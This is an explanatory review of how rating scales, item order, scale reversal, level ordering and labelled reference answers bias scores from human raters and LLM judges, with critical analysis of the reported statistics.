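Cooper and Yamagishi, who collected these figures, suggest that the range effect may be partly responsible. As speech synthesis improved, researchers compared Tacotron 2 with better and better systems, which unintentionally narrowed the range of quality. But they say the comparison isn't valid, because the tests used different listeners, sentences, training data, settings, rating increments and vocoders (the component that produces the final sound).

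Some of those differences could have made the speech itself worse. *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2025) lists Tacotron 2 at 3.52 and notes that it scores much lower on LJSpeech, a public set of recordings, than in the original paper. The falling scores are therefore weak evidence for the range effect, but they are a good reason not to compare a new system's 4.2 with a score from another test.

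Cooper and colleagues advise researchers who want to compare their system with others to include those systems in their own listening test. This makes the scores comparable, but the size of the gaps still depends on which systems are in the test. A half-point gap between two systems may be a small difference that listeners magnified because no other system in the test was much better or worse.

People who train software to predict ratings often combine scores from several tests. *WTMOS* (2026) uses training data that includes clips rated in both the original BVCC test and one of the narrower ones, and it averages the two scores. If a clip scored 4.2 among 187 systems and 3.2 among 46, its label would be 3.7, which neither group of listeners gave it.

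Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made predicting ratings across different listening tests part of *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025*. Listeners rated speech at three sampling rates (which limit how much high-frequency detail a recording can contain), first in a separate test for each rate and then in a test that mixed all three. Entrants trained their software on ratings from the separate tests and had to predict those in the mixed test. Their largest errors were on clips at the lowest rate, 16 kHz. In the training data, those clips had only been compared with one another, so the software probably had little information about how listeners would rate them alongside higher-rate recordings.

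### The effect of the item just rated

A score can depend on the output the rater scored just before, even when the set of systems stays the same. A very good output might lower the next score through contrast or raise it through anchoring.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for both effects in existing data. Their largest dataset contained ratings of machine translations from Spanish to English, made on a 100-point slider. There were 12 batches of 100 items, and at least 15 people rated each batch in the same order. After standardizing each person's scores, Mathur and colleagues fitted this equation:

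score = b₀ + b₁ × (same person's previous score) + b₂ × (quality of the item) + noise

The coefficient b₁ is zero if the previous score has no influence. It was 0.03 for reliable workers, so a previous score one standard deviation higher was associated with a next score 0.03 standard deviations higher. It was 0.19 for workers who failed the quality checks. Among reliable workers, b₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were getting used to the scale.

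The effect looks negligible in those figures but larger in a simpler comparison. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. Averaging 15 people's scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the items in the same order and so shared the same bias.

The two results are hard to reconcile. The averages of the best and worst thirds of a normal set of scores are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a b₁ of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07. The equation probably underestimates the effect, because its measure of quality was the average score from workers who had all seen the same order, and that average already included any influence they shared. The simpler comparison may overestimate the effect, because it didn't account for the quality of the next translation. The true effect is probably in between, which is small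 for a system's average score but could matter for a single translation.

The direction also depends on the task. Mathur and colleagues found that reliable workers tended to avoid repeating their last answer when deciding whether one sentence followed from another or which of two events came first. This could be a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical answers must be about to end. Reliable workers who rated emotions in news headlines showed no clear effect, possibly because they gave six other ratings between ratings of the same emotion.

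A long run of similar items may have the opposite effect on ratings from a single previous score. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. This is only one person's impression, but it is what we would expect if the annotator was comparing each text with recent ones.

Judgments can also drift over a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 people who each worked through up to 50 tweets. People were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Fatigue or growing used to the material could explain this, but Beck and colleagues can't tell which, because everyone given the same batch saw the tweets in the same order.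 They also don't rule out a fault in the original randomization.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) analysed ratings from 94 people who read or listened to pairs of chatbot replies from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. The second reply in each pair scored about 2.6 points higher, with no clear difference between text and speech. Ratings did not change systematically over the 20 pairs.

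Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a different random order, which is an easy remedy for these effects. The influence of the previous item then varies between raters and mostly averages out. Randomizing does not reduce the range effect, because every rater still hears or reads the same set of competitors.

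## The same answers scored on longer, shorter and reversed scales

Changing the length or direction of a scale gives a rater no new information about an output. If ratings depended only on quality, a reply that gets 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 would get 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a reply that gets 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 would get 2 if the scale were reversed so that 1 was the best score. Experiments on people and on LLM judges show that neither conversion is reliable, although the evidence is much stronger for direction than for length.

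### Scales of 5, 10 and 100 points

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The LLM judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-7B, which date from 2024 and 2025. Both students and models could give fractional scores, so the shorter scales allowed distinctions as fine as the longest one. The students used each scale in a separate session, with about a week or more between sessions, which made it harder to remember their earlier scores.

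For each item, Li and colleagues averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately, then calculated the ICC between the two sets of averages. They used a version of the ICC that falls if the models are consistently harsher or more lenient than people. The ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100, and they concluded that the 0–5 scale brings models' scores closest to people's.

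The 150 items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. The last column of the table is a rough 95% margin of error for the 0–5 figure, calculated here because the paper gives none.

| Benchmark and task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 | Margin (±) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.07 |
| MoralChoice, ethical decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.08 |
| ToxiGen, toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.10 |
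| SummEval, news summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.26 |
| TruthfulQA, truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 0.27 |
| MT-Bench, open-ended chatbot replies | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.29 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.04 |

The margins come from a standard approximation for two sets of scores on n items:

margin ≈ 1.96 × (1 − ICC²) / √(n − 1)

The approximation agrees with a worked example in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024), where estimating an ICC of 0.70 to within 0.05 takes 401 items. Twenty-five items are far too few for that precision, and they are also below the minimum of 30 in a rule of thumb cited in *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*.

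In every benchmark, the gaps between scales are smaller than the margin. MT-Bench is the only benchmark where the 0–10 scale did best, but its margin is almost 0.3, so there is little reason to look for a cause.

The pooled gap between 0–5 and 0–10 is harder to dismiss. The same people and models scored the same items on every scale, so an unusual sample of items would shift all three ICCs in a similar direction, leaving the gaps between them more stable than their margins of error imply. The gap of 0.048 would be statistically reliable if the errors in the two figures had a correlation of about 0.6, which is plausible. The gap between 0–5 and 0–100 would need a correlation above 0.95. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because the approximation ignores uncertainty about whether models are harsher than people overall. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA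 Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025) describes more complete methods, but they require the individual ratings.

Even if the gap is real, it might reflect a few students more than the scale. The ICC with the models fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale for the six men, but only from 0.831 to 0.805 for the six women. The men also agreed less with one another on 0–10 (0.836, compared with 0.904 on 0–5), while the women's agreement with one another hardly changed. Two or three men rating poorly in one session could produce that pattern.

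Li and colleagues also reran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At every temperature, both models agreed with people less on the 0–10 scale than on the 0–5 scale. But all eight comparisons used the same human scores, so any quirk in those scores would affect all eight. Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale rose from 0.704 at one temperature to 0.784 at another, a bigger change than the pooled gap between scales.

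This evidence does not yet justify adopting the 0–5 scale. The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC with human ratings was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral-7B.

Li and colleagues used all 5,497 items in the six benchmarks to test whether each judge agreed with itself across scales. They converted every score to a range from 0 to 1, so a judge that simply rescaled its scores would have an intraclass correlation near 1. The average over the six judges was 0.958 on MoralChoice and 0.949 on ToxiGen, but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B had 0.479 and Llama had 0.868.

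This drop on open-ended tasks probably overstates the effect of the scale. An ICC is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between items, so it falls when the items are all of similar quality, even if the scores for each item are just as close. On the 0–5 scale, the average scores from people and models were closer on MT-Bench (8.5% of the scale apart) than on STS-B (10.2%), yet MT-Bench had a far lower ICC. The judges also ran at a temperature of 1, which makes their scores vary from run to run, so some of the disagreement between scales would have occurred even if the scale had stayed the same. Li and colleagues don't report how closely a judge's scores match when it uses the same scale twice.

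### Minus five to five

Changing the numbers on a scale can also change the ratings, even when the scale's length stays the same. In 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life, and showed them a ladder with eleven steps from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps were numbered from 0 to 10 for about half of them and from −5 to 5 for the rest. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report in *Rating Scales* that 34% of people chose one of the lowest six steps on the 0 to 10 ladder, but only 13% did on the −5 to 5 ladder. With both ladders coded from 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second.

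Schwarz and colleagues found a similar shift when students rated their parents' success, so a dislike of giving oneself a negative number may not fully explain the effect. In another experiment, they told 22 students how somebody else had rated his satisfaction with his health, and asked them to guess how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. The average guess was 2.2 visits if he had chosen −4 on the scale from −5 to 5, and 1.0 if he had chosen the equivalent step, 1, on the scale from 0 to 10.

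Their explanation is that people use the numbers to work out what the labels mean. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0, but failure next to a −5. Someone with an unremarkable career might accept the first description and reject the second. This differs from scale distortion, in which the words keep their meaning and the rater uses the numbers differently, though both would look the same in a table of scores.

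The direction of the shift seems to depend on the question. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analysed interviews with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain who rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". On a scale from −5 to 5, 82% put the effect on the world's people in the negative half, compared with 71% on a scale from 0 to 10. Negative numbers lowered the average on all five questions, the reverse of the German result, although the differences were small (0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations).

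A visible zero might explain both results by marking the neutral point, so that people with a mild opinion make sure to choose a number on the correct side of it. Most Germans thought their lives had gone fairly well, so their ratings moved up, while most people think climate change is bad, so their ratings moved down. But Bottoni and Aizpurua also describe a 1995 experiment in which negative numbers raised people's ratings of how entertaining television adverts are compared with programmes, which doesn't fit this explanation because presumably few people prefer the adverts.

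People interpret a level's description and its number together. Renumbering the levels on a scale for AI outputs can therefore change what raters think they are being asked, even if the descriptions stay the same.

### When 1 means excellent

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether LLM judges follow the level descriptions or the numbers. They kept the criteria the same but reversed the numbering, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". To compare the two sets of scores, they converted each reversed score s to 6 − s, or to 11 − s on a ten-point scale.

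Suppose a judge considers a reply good and gives it a 4 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale it should give a 2, which converts back to 6 − 2 = 4. If it gives a 4 again, that converts to 6 − 4 = 2, which rates the same reply as poor. The test can't detect this error when the judge gives a 3, because a 3 converts to itself, so a judge that gave every reply a 3 would pass.

Even at a temperature of 0, which should minimize randomness, LLM judges don't always repeat their own scores. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal scale twice and measured how often the two runs gave exactly the same score. They then subtracted the agreement between normal and reversed scores:

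cost of reversal = repeat agreement − agreement after reversal

Correcting for how often each model repeats its own scores changes the conclusions. On SummEval, reversing the scale affected Gemma-4-31B more than GPT-5.4, even though their normal and reversed scores matched about equally often (80.8% and 81.9% of ratings). Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%, so the reversal lowered agreement by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma and 4.2 for GPT-5.4 (from unrounded figures). The reversal therefore explains most of Gemma's mismatches, while most of GPT-5.4's came from ordinary inconsistency.

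Kim and colleagues calculated this loss for seven judges on five benchmarks. Besides SummEval and MT-Bench, they used BiGGen-Bench, which has separate level descriptions for every question. They also used JudgeBench and RewardBench, which contain pairs of responses in which one is known to be better.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench (1–10) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
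| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

In 30 of the 35 combinations, the loss exceeded the 0.02 that Kim and colleagues allowed for noise. In 25 of those, the confidence interval also lay entirely above zero. The losses on MT-Bench look larger mainly because exact matches are harder to achieve on a ten-point scale, so they aren't evidence that longer scales are more fragile. The results for the three models accessed through OpenAI's API (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4) have much wider confidence intervals and are therefore less certain.

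Using a larger model did not prevent the loss. The larger Qwen model lost more than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks. Consistent scoring did not prevent it either. Gemma-4-31B reproduced its own scores almost perfectly on SummEval but still had one of the largest losses, so a developer who checked judges only by running them twice would have picked the wrong model.

On SummEval, six of the seven judges lost the least on consistency (whether the source article supports the summary's claims) and the most on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges depend less on the numbers when they have something to check the output against. That would also fit the lower agreement across scales that Li and colleagues saw on open-ended tasks. Kim and colleagues are tentative about this explanation because safety was among the most affected abilities on BiGGen-Bench, even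 though its criteria are fairly explicit.

An exact-match measure treats a one-point change the same as a four-point change, so it doesn't show how far the scores moved. Rankings are more informative for people comparing systems, and they mostly stayed the same. On SummEval, reversing the scale changed the order of the systems only slightly more than rerunning the normal scale did, except with GPT-4o-mini. On BiGGen-Bench, the order changed for two judges, GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120B, but with only four systems, a single swap has a large effect.

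When GPT-4o-mini scored part of SummEval twice in each direction, it repeated 90.2% of its scores on the normal scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but scores from the two directions matched only 65.0% of the time. The reversed scores were almost as repeatable as the normal ones, which is some evidence that the mismatch isn't due to confusion about the reversed scale. Confusion is still possible, because scales on which higher is better are presumably far more common in a model's training text, and a judge could misread the reversed scale in a consistent way. In that case, it may still use the normal scale properly.

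### Favourite numbers

A judge that tends to produce a particular digit, such as 4, regardless of the output would fail the reversal test, because it would give too many 4s whether 4 meant good or poor. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this tendency by asking models for a random number from the scale. On a five-point scale, an unbiased model would give each number a probability of 0.2. They tested five small open models from 2024, and none came close to an even spread. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B favoured the highest numbers, Gemma-2-9B favoured both ends, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B often produced a 1.

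Asato and colleagues used these probabilities to correct the judge's scores. For each score y, they calculated

B(y) = log U(y) − log P(y)

where U(y) is the even probability and P(y) is the probability of y when the model picks a random number. They multiplied B(y) by a strength λ and added it to the model's raw value for y before converting the raw values into probabilities. With λ = 1, this amounts to multiplying the judge's probability for each score by U(y) / P(y), and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

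For example, a judge might give a reply a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, for an expected score of 4.1. If the same model picks 3, 4 and 5 as random numbers with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the correction doubles the weight of the 3, leaves the 4 alone and halves the weight of the 5. The weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expected score drops to 4.0 / 1.1, or about 3.6.

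The correction worked best when the request for a random number came after a description of the rating task. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores for the five models. The last column shows results for an older method, which estimates the bias by having the judge score an input with no content, such as "N/A".

| Task | No correction | Random-number correction | Empty-input correction |
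|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.156 |

The correction's large gain on sentence similarity comes mostly from one judge model, Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

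The correction failed on chatbot replies. People most often gave these replies a 4, the top score, but four of the five judges gave most of them a 3. When the same models picked random numbers, they rarely chose 3, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. A model's favourite random number is evidently not always the number it overuses when judging. The correction also requires access to the model's probabilities and some human scores for setting λ. Kim and colleagues did not measure models' favourite numbers, so it is unknown whether these explain the results of the reversal test.

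### Favourite places in the list

Many prompts list the level descriptions one after another, which turns scoring into a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether judges favour certain positions in the list. The descriptions appeared in ten different orders, but each kept its number, so "Score 5" always meant the best answer. Every score appeared twice in each position, so a judge with no preference for any position would choose each one 20% of the time, however good or bad the outputs were.

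On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last line 31.4% of the time and the first line 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first line more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The usual list runs from 1 to 5, with the top score on the last line, so it should raise Gemma-3-27B's scores and lower GPT-OSS-20B's.

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of levels. For five of the six judges, the preference was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. For Gemma-3-27B, it roughly doubled from five levels to nine. These results are a better reason to choose a short scale than the small differences in ICC between 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, though they apply only to prompts that list every level.

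Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Writing the levels as a paragraph instead of a list made the preference about a fifth stronger. Giving the judges two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third.

A bias toward certain positions in the list could also explain part of the drop in performance when the scale is reversed. On BiGGen-Bench, Kim and colleagues reversed the scale by reassigning the descriptions to different scores. If the list still ran from 1 to 5, the description of an excellent answer moved from the last line to the first, so both its score and its position changed. Changing only one at a time would show which matters more.

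### Averaging over directions and orders

Averaging scores from a scale and its reversed version may cancel a bias toward higher or lower numbers. Suppose a judge tends to write numbers half a point too high on a 1-to-5 scale. A reply that deserves a 3 gets 3.5 on the normal scale and 3.5 on the reversed one, which converts back to 2.5, so the average is 3. But if the bias is only 0.2 on the reversed scale, that score converts back to 2.8 and the average is 3.15. The bias cancels completely only if it is the same size on both scales, which isn't guaranteed.

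Kim and colleagues found that averaging a judge's scores from the normal and reversed scales usually brought them closer to human ratings. Compared with a single score on the normal scale, the average raised the rank correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, by 0.003 to 0.040. On MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, where the test was whether the better of two responses got the higher score, averaging improved accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations. The four open-weight judges gained about 3 percentage points on RewardBench.

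This comparison favours averaging because it sets two scores against one. Averaging any two scores reduces noise, and the resulting half-points break ties. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared the average of one normal and one reversed score with the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores, for the four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. Mixing directions did not reliably beat both alternatives in any of the 20 combinations.

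For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, averaging one normal and one reversed score beat averaging two normal scores by 2.84 percentage points, but beat averaging two reversed scores by only 0.19 points. The reversed scale was therefore about 2.65 points better on its own, so comparing the mix only with two normal scores would overstate the benefit of cancellation. For gpt-oss-120B on the same benchmark, the reversed scale was about 2.2 points better. These results also count against the idea that reversed scales merely confuse judges, at least on this benchmark. Averaging both directions is a reasonable precaution for a developer who doesn't know which one suits a judge, but it takes two scores per answer instead of one and may do no better than repeating the better direction.

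Xu and colleagues compared the average score over ten balanced orders of the scale's levels with ten scores from the usual order. Balanced orders reliably improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.018 to 0.083. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones. For the judges that improved, three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%.

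Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage over the usual order to removing bias, but their comparison can't establish that. At a temperature of 0, a judge that sees the same prompt ten times gives almost the same score each time, so averaging those scores removes hardly any noise. Ten different orders produce somewhat different scores, and their average would be more precise even if the judge didn't favour any position. One of the paper's own results supports this explanation. Raising the temperature improved Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with human ratings on a set of stories from 0.22 to 0.31 without reducing its preference for certain positions.

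The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, moving a typical criterion up or down the list changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The largest change was 0.8 points. Shuffling the level descriptions doesn't remove this effect, so a developer would also have to shuffle the criteria or ask about each one separately.

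Small shifts in scores can change which output ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt, once by their scores under the usual order of levels and once by their average scores over balanced orders. The top response changed for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. It changed for 21% to 38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no bias towards any position in the order, so position bias can't be the whole explanation. When four responses have nearly equal scores, any small change to the prompt may put a different one first.

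## A reference answer labelled with a score

Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, were using an LLM judge to score a financial advice assistant when they added one example of a 4-point answer to its prompt. The judge's scores for other, unrelated answers shifted. This led Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, to test how far scores move when the answer stays the same and the rest of the prompt changes. (They are a different team from the one that compared scales of 5, 10 and 100 points.)

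The judges were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, all from 2024 or 2025 and run at temperature 0. Each wrote feedback and then gave a whole number from 1 to 5. The baseline prompt described the levels in order from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. Li and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v), or added a reference answer with its score. A 5 always meant the best answer, unlike in the reversed scales that Kim and colleagues tested.

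The answers came from four benchmarks. BiGGen-Bench supplied 2,780 and FLASK 2,001, both with human scores. MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench supplied 320 each, and for these Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1's scores as the standard. Only BiGGen-Bench and FLASK have reference answers, which Li and colleagues treated as scoring 5. To get reference answers for scores 1 to 4, they had GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o write an answer to fit the description of that score and had the other model check it, repeating this until the answer matched the description.

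The experiment did not quite test the original observation, because the example in the financial prompt apparently answered a different question from the ones being scored, while every reference in the experiment answered the same question.

### How many scores changed

Li and colleagues measured changes in two ways. The flip rate is the share of items whose score differs from the baseline. The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average size of the difference, counting unchanged items as zero:

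flip rate = (number of changed scores) / n

MAD = (sum of |new score − baseline score|) / n

Suppose a judge gives five answers 3, 4, 2, 5 and 4 at baseline, and 3, 5, 2, 3 and 4 after a change to the prompt. Two of the five scores changed, so the flip rate is 40%. The absolute differences are 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0, so the MAD is 0.6. Dividing the MAD by the flip rate gives 1.5 points, the average size of the changes. Neither measure shows whether scores went up or down, or whether the new scores are better.

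Adding a reference answer labelled with a score of 5 changed between 35% and 49% of scores. Each cell in the table shows the flip rate (%) on BiGGen-Bench, then on FLASK.

| Judge | Levels from 5 to 1 | Levels in random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference marked 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 / 23 | 23 / 25 | 18 / 18 | 17 / 16 | 46 / 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 / 22 | 31 / 33 | 20 / 18 | 20 / 18 | 39 / 45 |
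| Qwen3-32B | 29 / 26 | 26 / 30 | 25 / 24 | 29 / 28 | 38 / 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 / 32 | 35 / 37 | 31 / 28 | 33 / 34 | 36 / 41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31 / 27 | 28 / 33 | 25 / 26 | 22 / 23 | 35 / 49 |

In nine of the ten combinations of judge and benchmark, the reference changed more scores than any other change to the prompt did. The exception was Qwen3-8B on BiGGen-Bench, where listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed more scores. The reference also caused bigger changes on FLASK, where GPT-4o's changed scores moved by about 1.6 points on average, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for the other changes to the prompt.

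Some of the smaller flip rates may be mostly noise. Li and colleagues don't report how often a judge changed its score when the baseline prompt was repeated. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave a different score on about 14% of repeats even at a temperature of 0. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that at a temperature of 0.7, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for the same answer. GPT-4o's flip rates of 16% to 18% with letters and Roman numerals are close to these rates, but its 46% with a reference answer is far above them.

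Li and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are more stable. That holds when the order of the levels is changed: GPT-4o changed fewer scores than Qwen3-8B on all four benchmarks. But when the judges had a reference on BiGGen-Bench, GPT-4o changed more scores than any other judge. This is hard to explain if every change is a malfunction, and makes more sense if GPT-4o changed some scores because it compared the answer with the reference and found something it had missed.

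### Whether the new scores were better

Giving the judges a reference answer marked 5 produced some of the best agreement with human scores that Li and colleagues found. They show most of these results only in a graph, but GPT-4o's can be calculated from their tables. Its rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.605 on BiGGen-Bench and from 0.553 to 0.634 on FLASK. Changing the order or labels of the levels never raised GPT-4o's correlation above 0.595 on BiGGen-Bench or 0.575 on FLASK.

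The comparison slightly favours the reference, because GPT-4o's scores with a reference were majority votes over three runs. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) found in *The BIGGEN BENCH* that voting over three samples raised the average Pearson correlation between people's scores and those of Prometheus-2, an open model trained for grading, by 0.03. GPT-4o's Pearson correlation was 0.02 higher with a reference on BiGGen-Bench and 0.06 higher on FLASK. Voting might therefore explain the gain on BiGGen-Bench, but probably not the one on FLASK.

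So the change that usually moved the most scores also seems to have improved accuracy the most, and a developer who looked only at flip rates would have rejected it. A flip rate counts corrections and new mistakes the same way. If people gave an answer a 3, changing the judge's score from 5 to 3 counts as one flip, and so does changing it from 3 to 5. The baseline scores correlated with human scores at about 0.5 to 0.57, so there was plenty of room for corrections.

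Two changes that gave the judge no information about the right answer also altered many scores without lowering their correlation with human or GPT-4.1 scores. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores on BiGGen-Bench, and their correlation with human scores went from 0.509 to 0.522. Using Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores on MT-Bench, the highest share in the experiment, and their correlation with GPT-4.1's scores went from 0.696 to 0.716. These gains are too small to recommend either change.

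Correlations also miss some changes in scores. If a judge lowered every score by one point, the flip rate would be 100%, but the correlation with human scores would not change. Better correlation is therefore good evidence that a reference helps a judge rank answers, but no evidence that it makes the scores themselves more accurate.

Li and colleagues also recommend unconventional scales, such as descending levels or letters. Their results support only descending levels, and only weakly. Descending levels improved the rank correlation with human scores in eight of ten combinations of judge and benchmark, by 0.002 to 0.032. Letters improved it in five of ten and Roman numerals in three. On MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, where judges were compared with GPT-4.1's scores instead, descending levels helped in only three of ten. GPT-4.1 had presumably scored the answers with the levels in the usual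 order, which would favour judges that saw the same order. A random order raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on both benchmarks that had them, although Li and colleagues warn that it tends to hurt every judge.

### What "accurate" meant

The human scores are not a neutral standard for testing references either. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), who created the FLASK benchmark, report that the people who scored its answers could see the reference answers. A judge given the same reference has the same information as the people whose scores it has to match. If the reference left out a legitimate alternative, both the judge and the people might mark that alternative down, which would raise the correlation between their scores.

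BiGGen-Bench recruited 102 crowd workers and kept 27 for the main work. To qualify, a worker's scores on a few test items had to correlate at 0.6 or higher with those of GPT-4-1106, a 2023 model. That model's prompt followed a template that, in the version Li and colleagues adapted, introduces the reference answer as worth 5. Some of the agreement between people and judges on BiGGen-Bench may therefore come from choosing people who already scored like a judge prompted this way.

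Despite both problems, the references may have helped the judges, because a correct answer is useful to anyone marking a maths problem. But the size of the improvement depends partly on what the human raters saw and how the researchers chose them.

### A number and an answer at the same time

The effect was much worse with references scored 1 to 4 than with those scored 5. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give scores close to the lower-scored reference's own. They were grading the same answers each time, so scores near 1 with one reference and near 4 with another could not all have been right.

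The scores moved toward the reference, as anchoring predicts, whereas range-frequency theory predicts that they would move away from it. Li and colleagues saw no comparable crowding at the top of the scale when the reference was marked 5. Perhaps the two effects largely cancelled out in that case. Scores also had less room to rise, at least for DeepSeek-V3, which gave more than half of the answers a 5 at baseline.

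But the judges may have responded to the reference's text rather than its number, because each reference added both at once and the better text always had the higher number. A judge might have ignored the number and given a 2 to anything that resembled the weak reference. The weak references were also machine-written, and an answer that a model has deliberately made mediocre may have odd, conspicuous flaws. GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the two models that wrote and checked these references, although it was not among the judges with the strongest pull. The 5-point references came from the benchmarks, where people had checked them, at least in BiGGen-Bench. The 4-point and 5-point references therefore differed partly in who had written them.

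To separate the effect of the score from the effect of the reference text, a study would need to show the same reference with different scores and with no score. The table shows a small version of this design and the combinations that Li and colleagues tested.

| Reference text | No score shown | Marked 2 | Marked 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tested (the baseline) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Weak answer | Not tested | Tested | Not tested |
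| Excellent answer | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |

Comparing scores across a row would show the effect of the number, and comparing them down a column would show the effect of the text. The experiment that showed people a human reply marked 100 did not separate these two effects either.

Even the full table would not show whether a judge's lower scores came from anchoring or from a reasonable inference about how strict the marking is. An excellent answer marked 2 suggests severe marking, so a conscientious marker would lower other scores to match. A test of whether a judge follows a number it knows to be meaningless would need a prompt stating that the score beside the reference was random.

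### Experiments that change only one of them

No published experiment seems to have filled in that table, though several in 2026 used part of the design. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) gives a judge the same audio clip with a correct or an incorrect label and measures how often the judge repeats the incorrect one. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) keeps the evidence about two database entries fixed, flips the displayed decision about whether they match, and measures the average shift in the score. In both, the label is the answer under discussion, not a score for a different answer.

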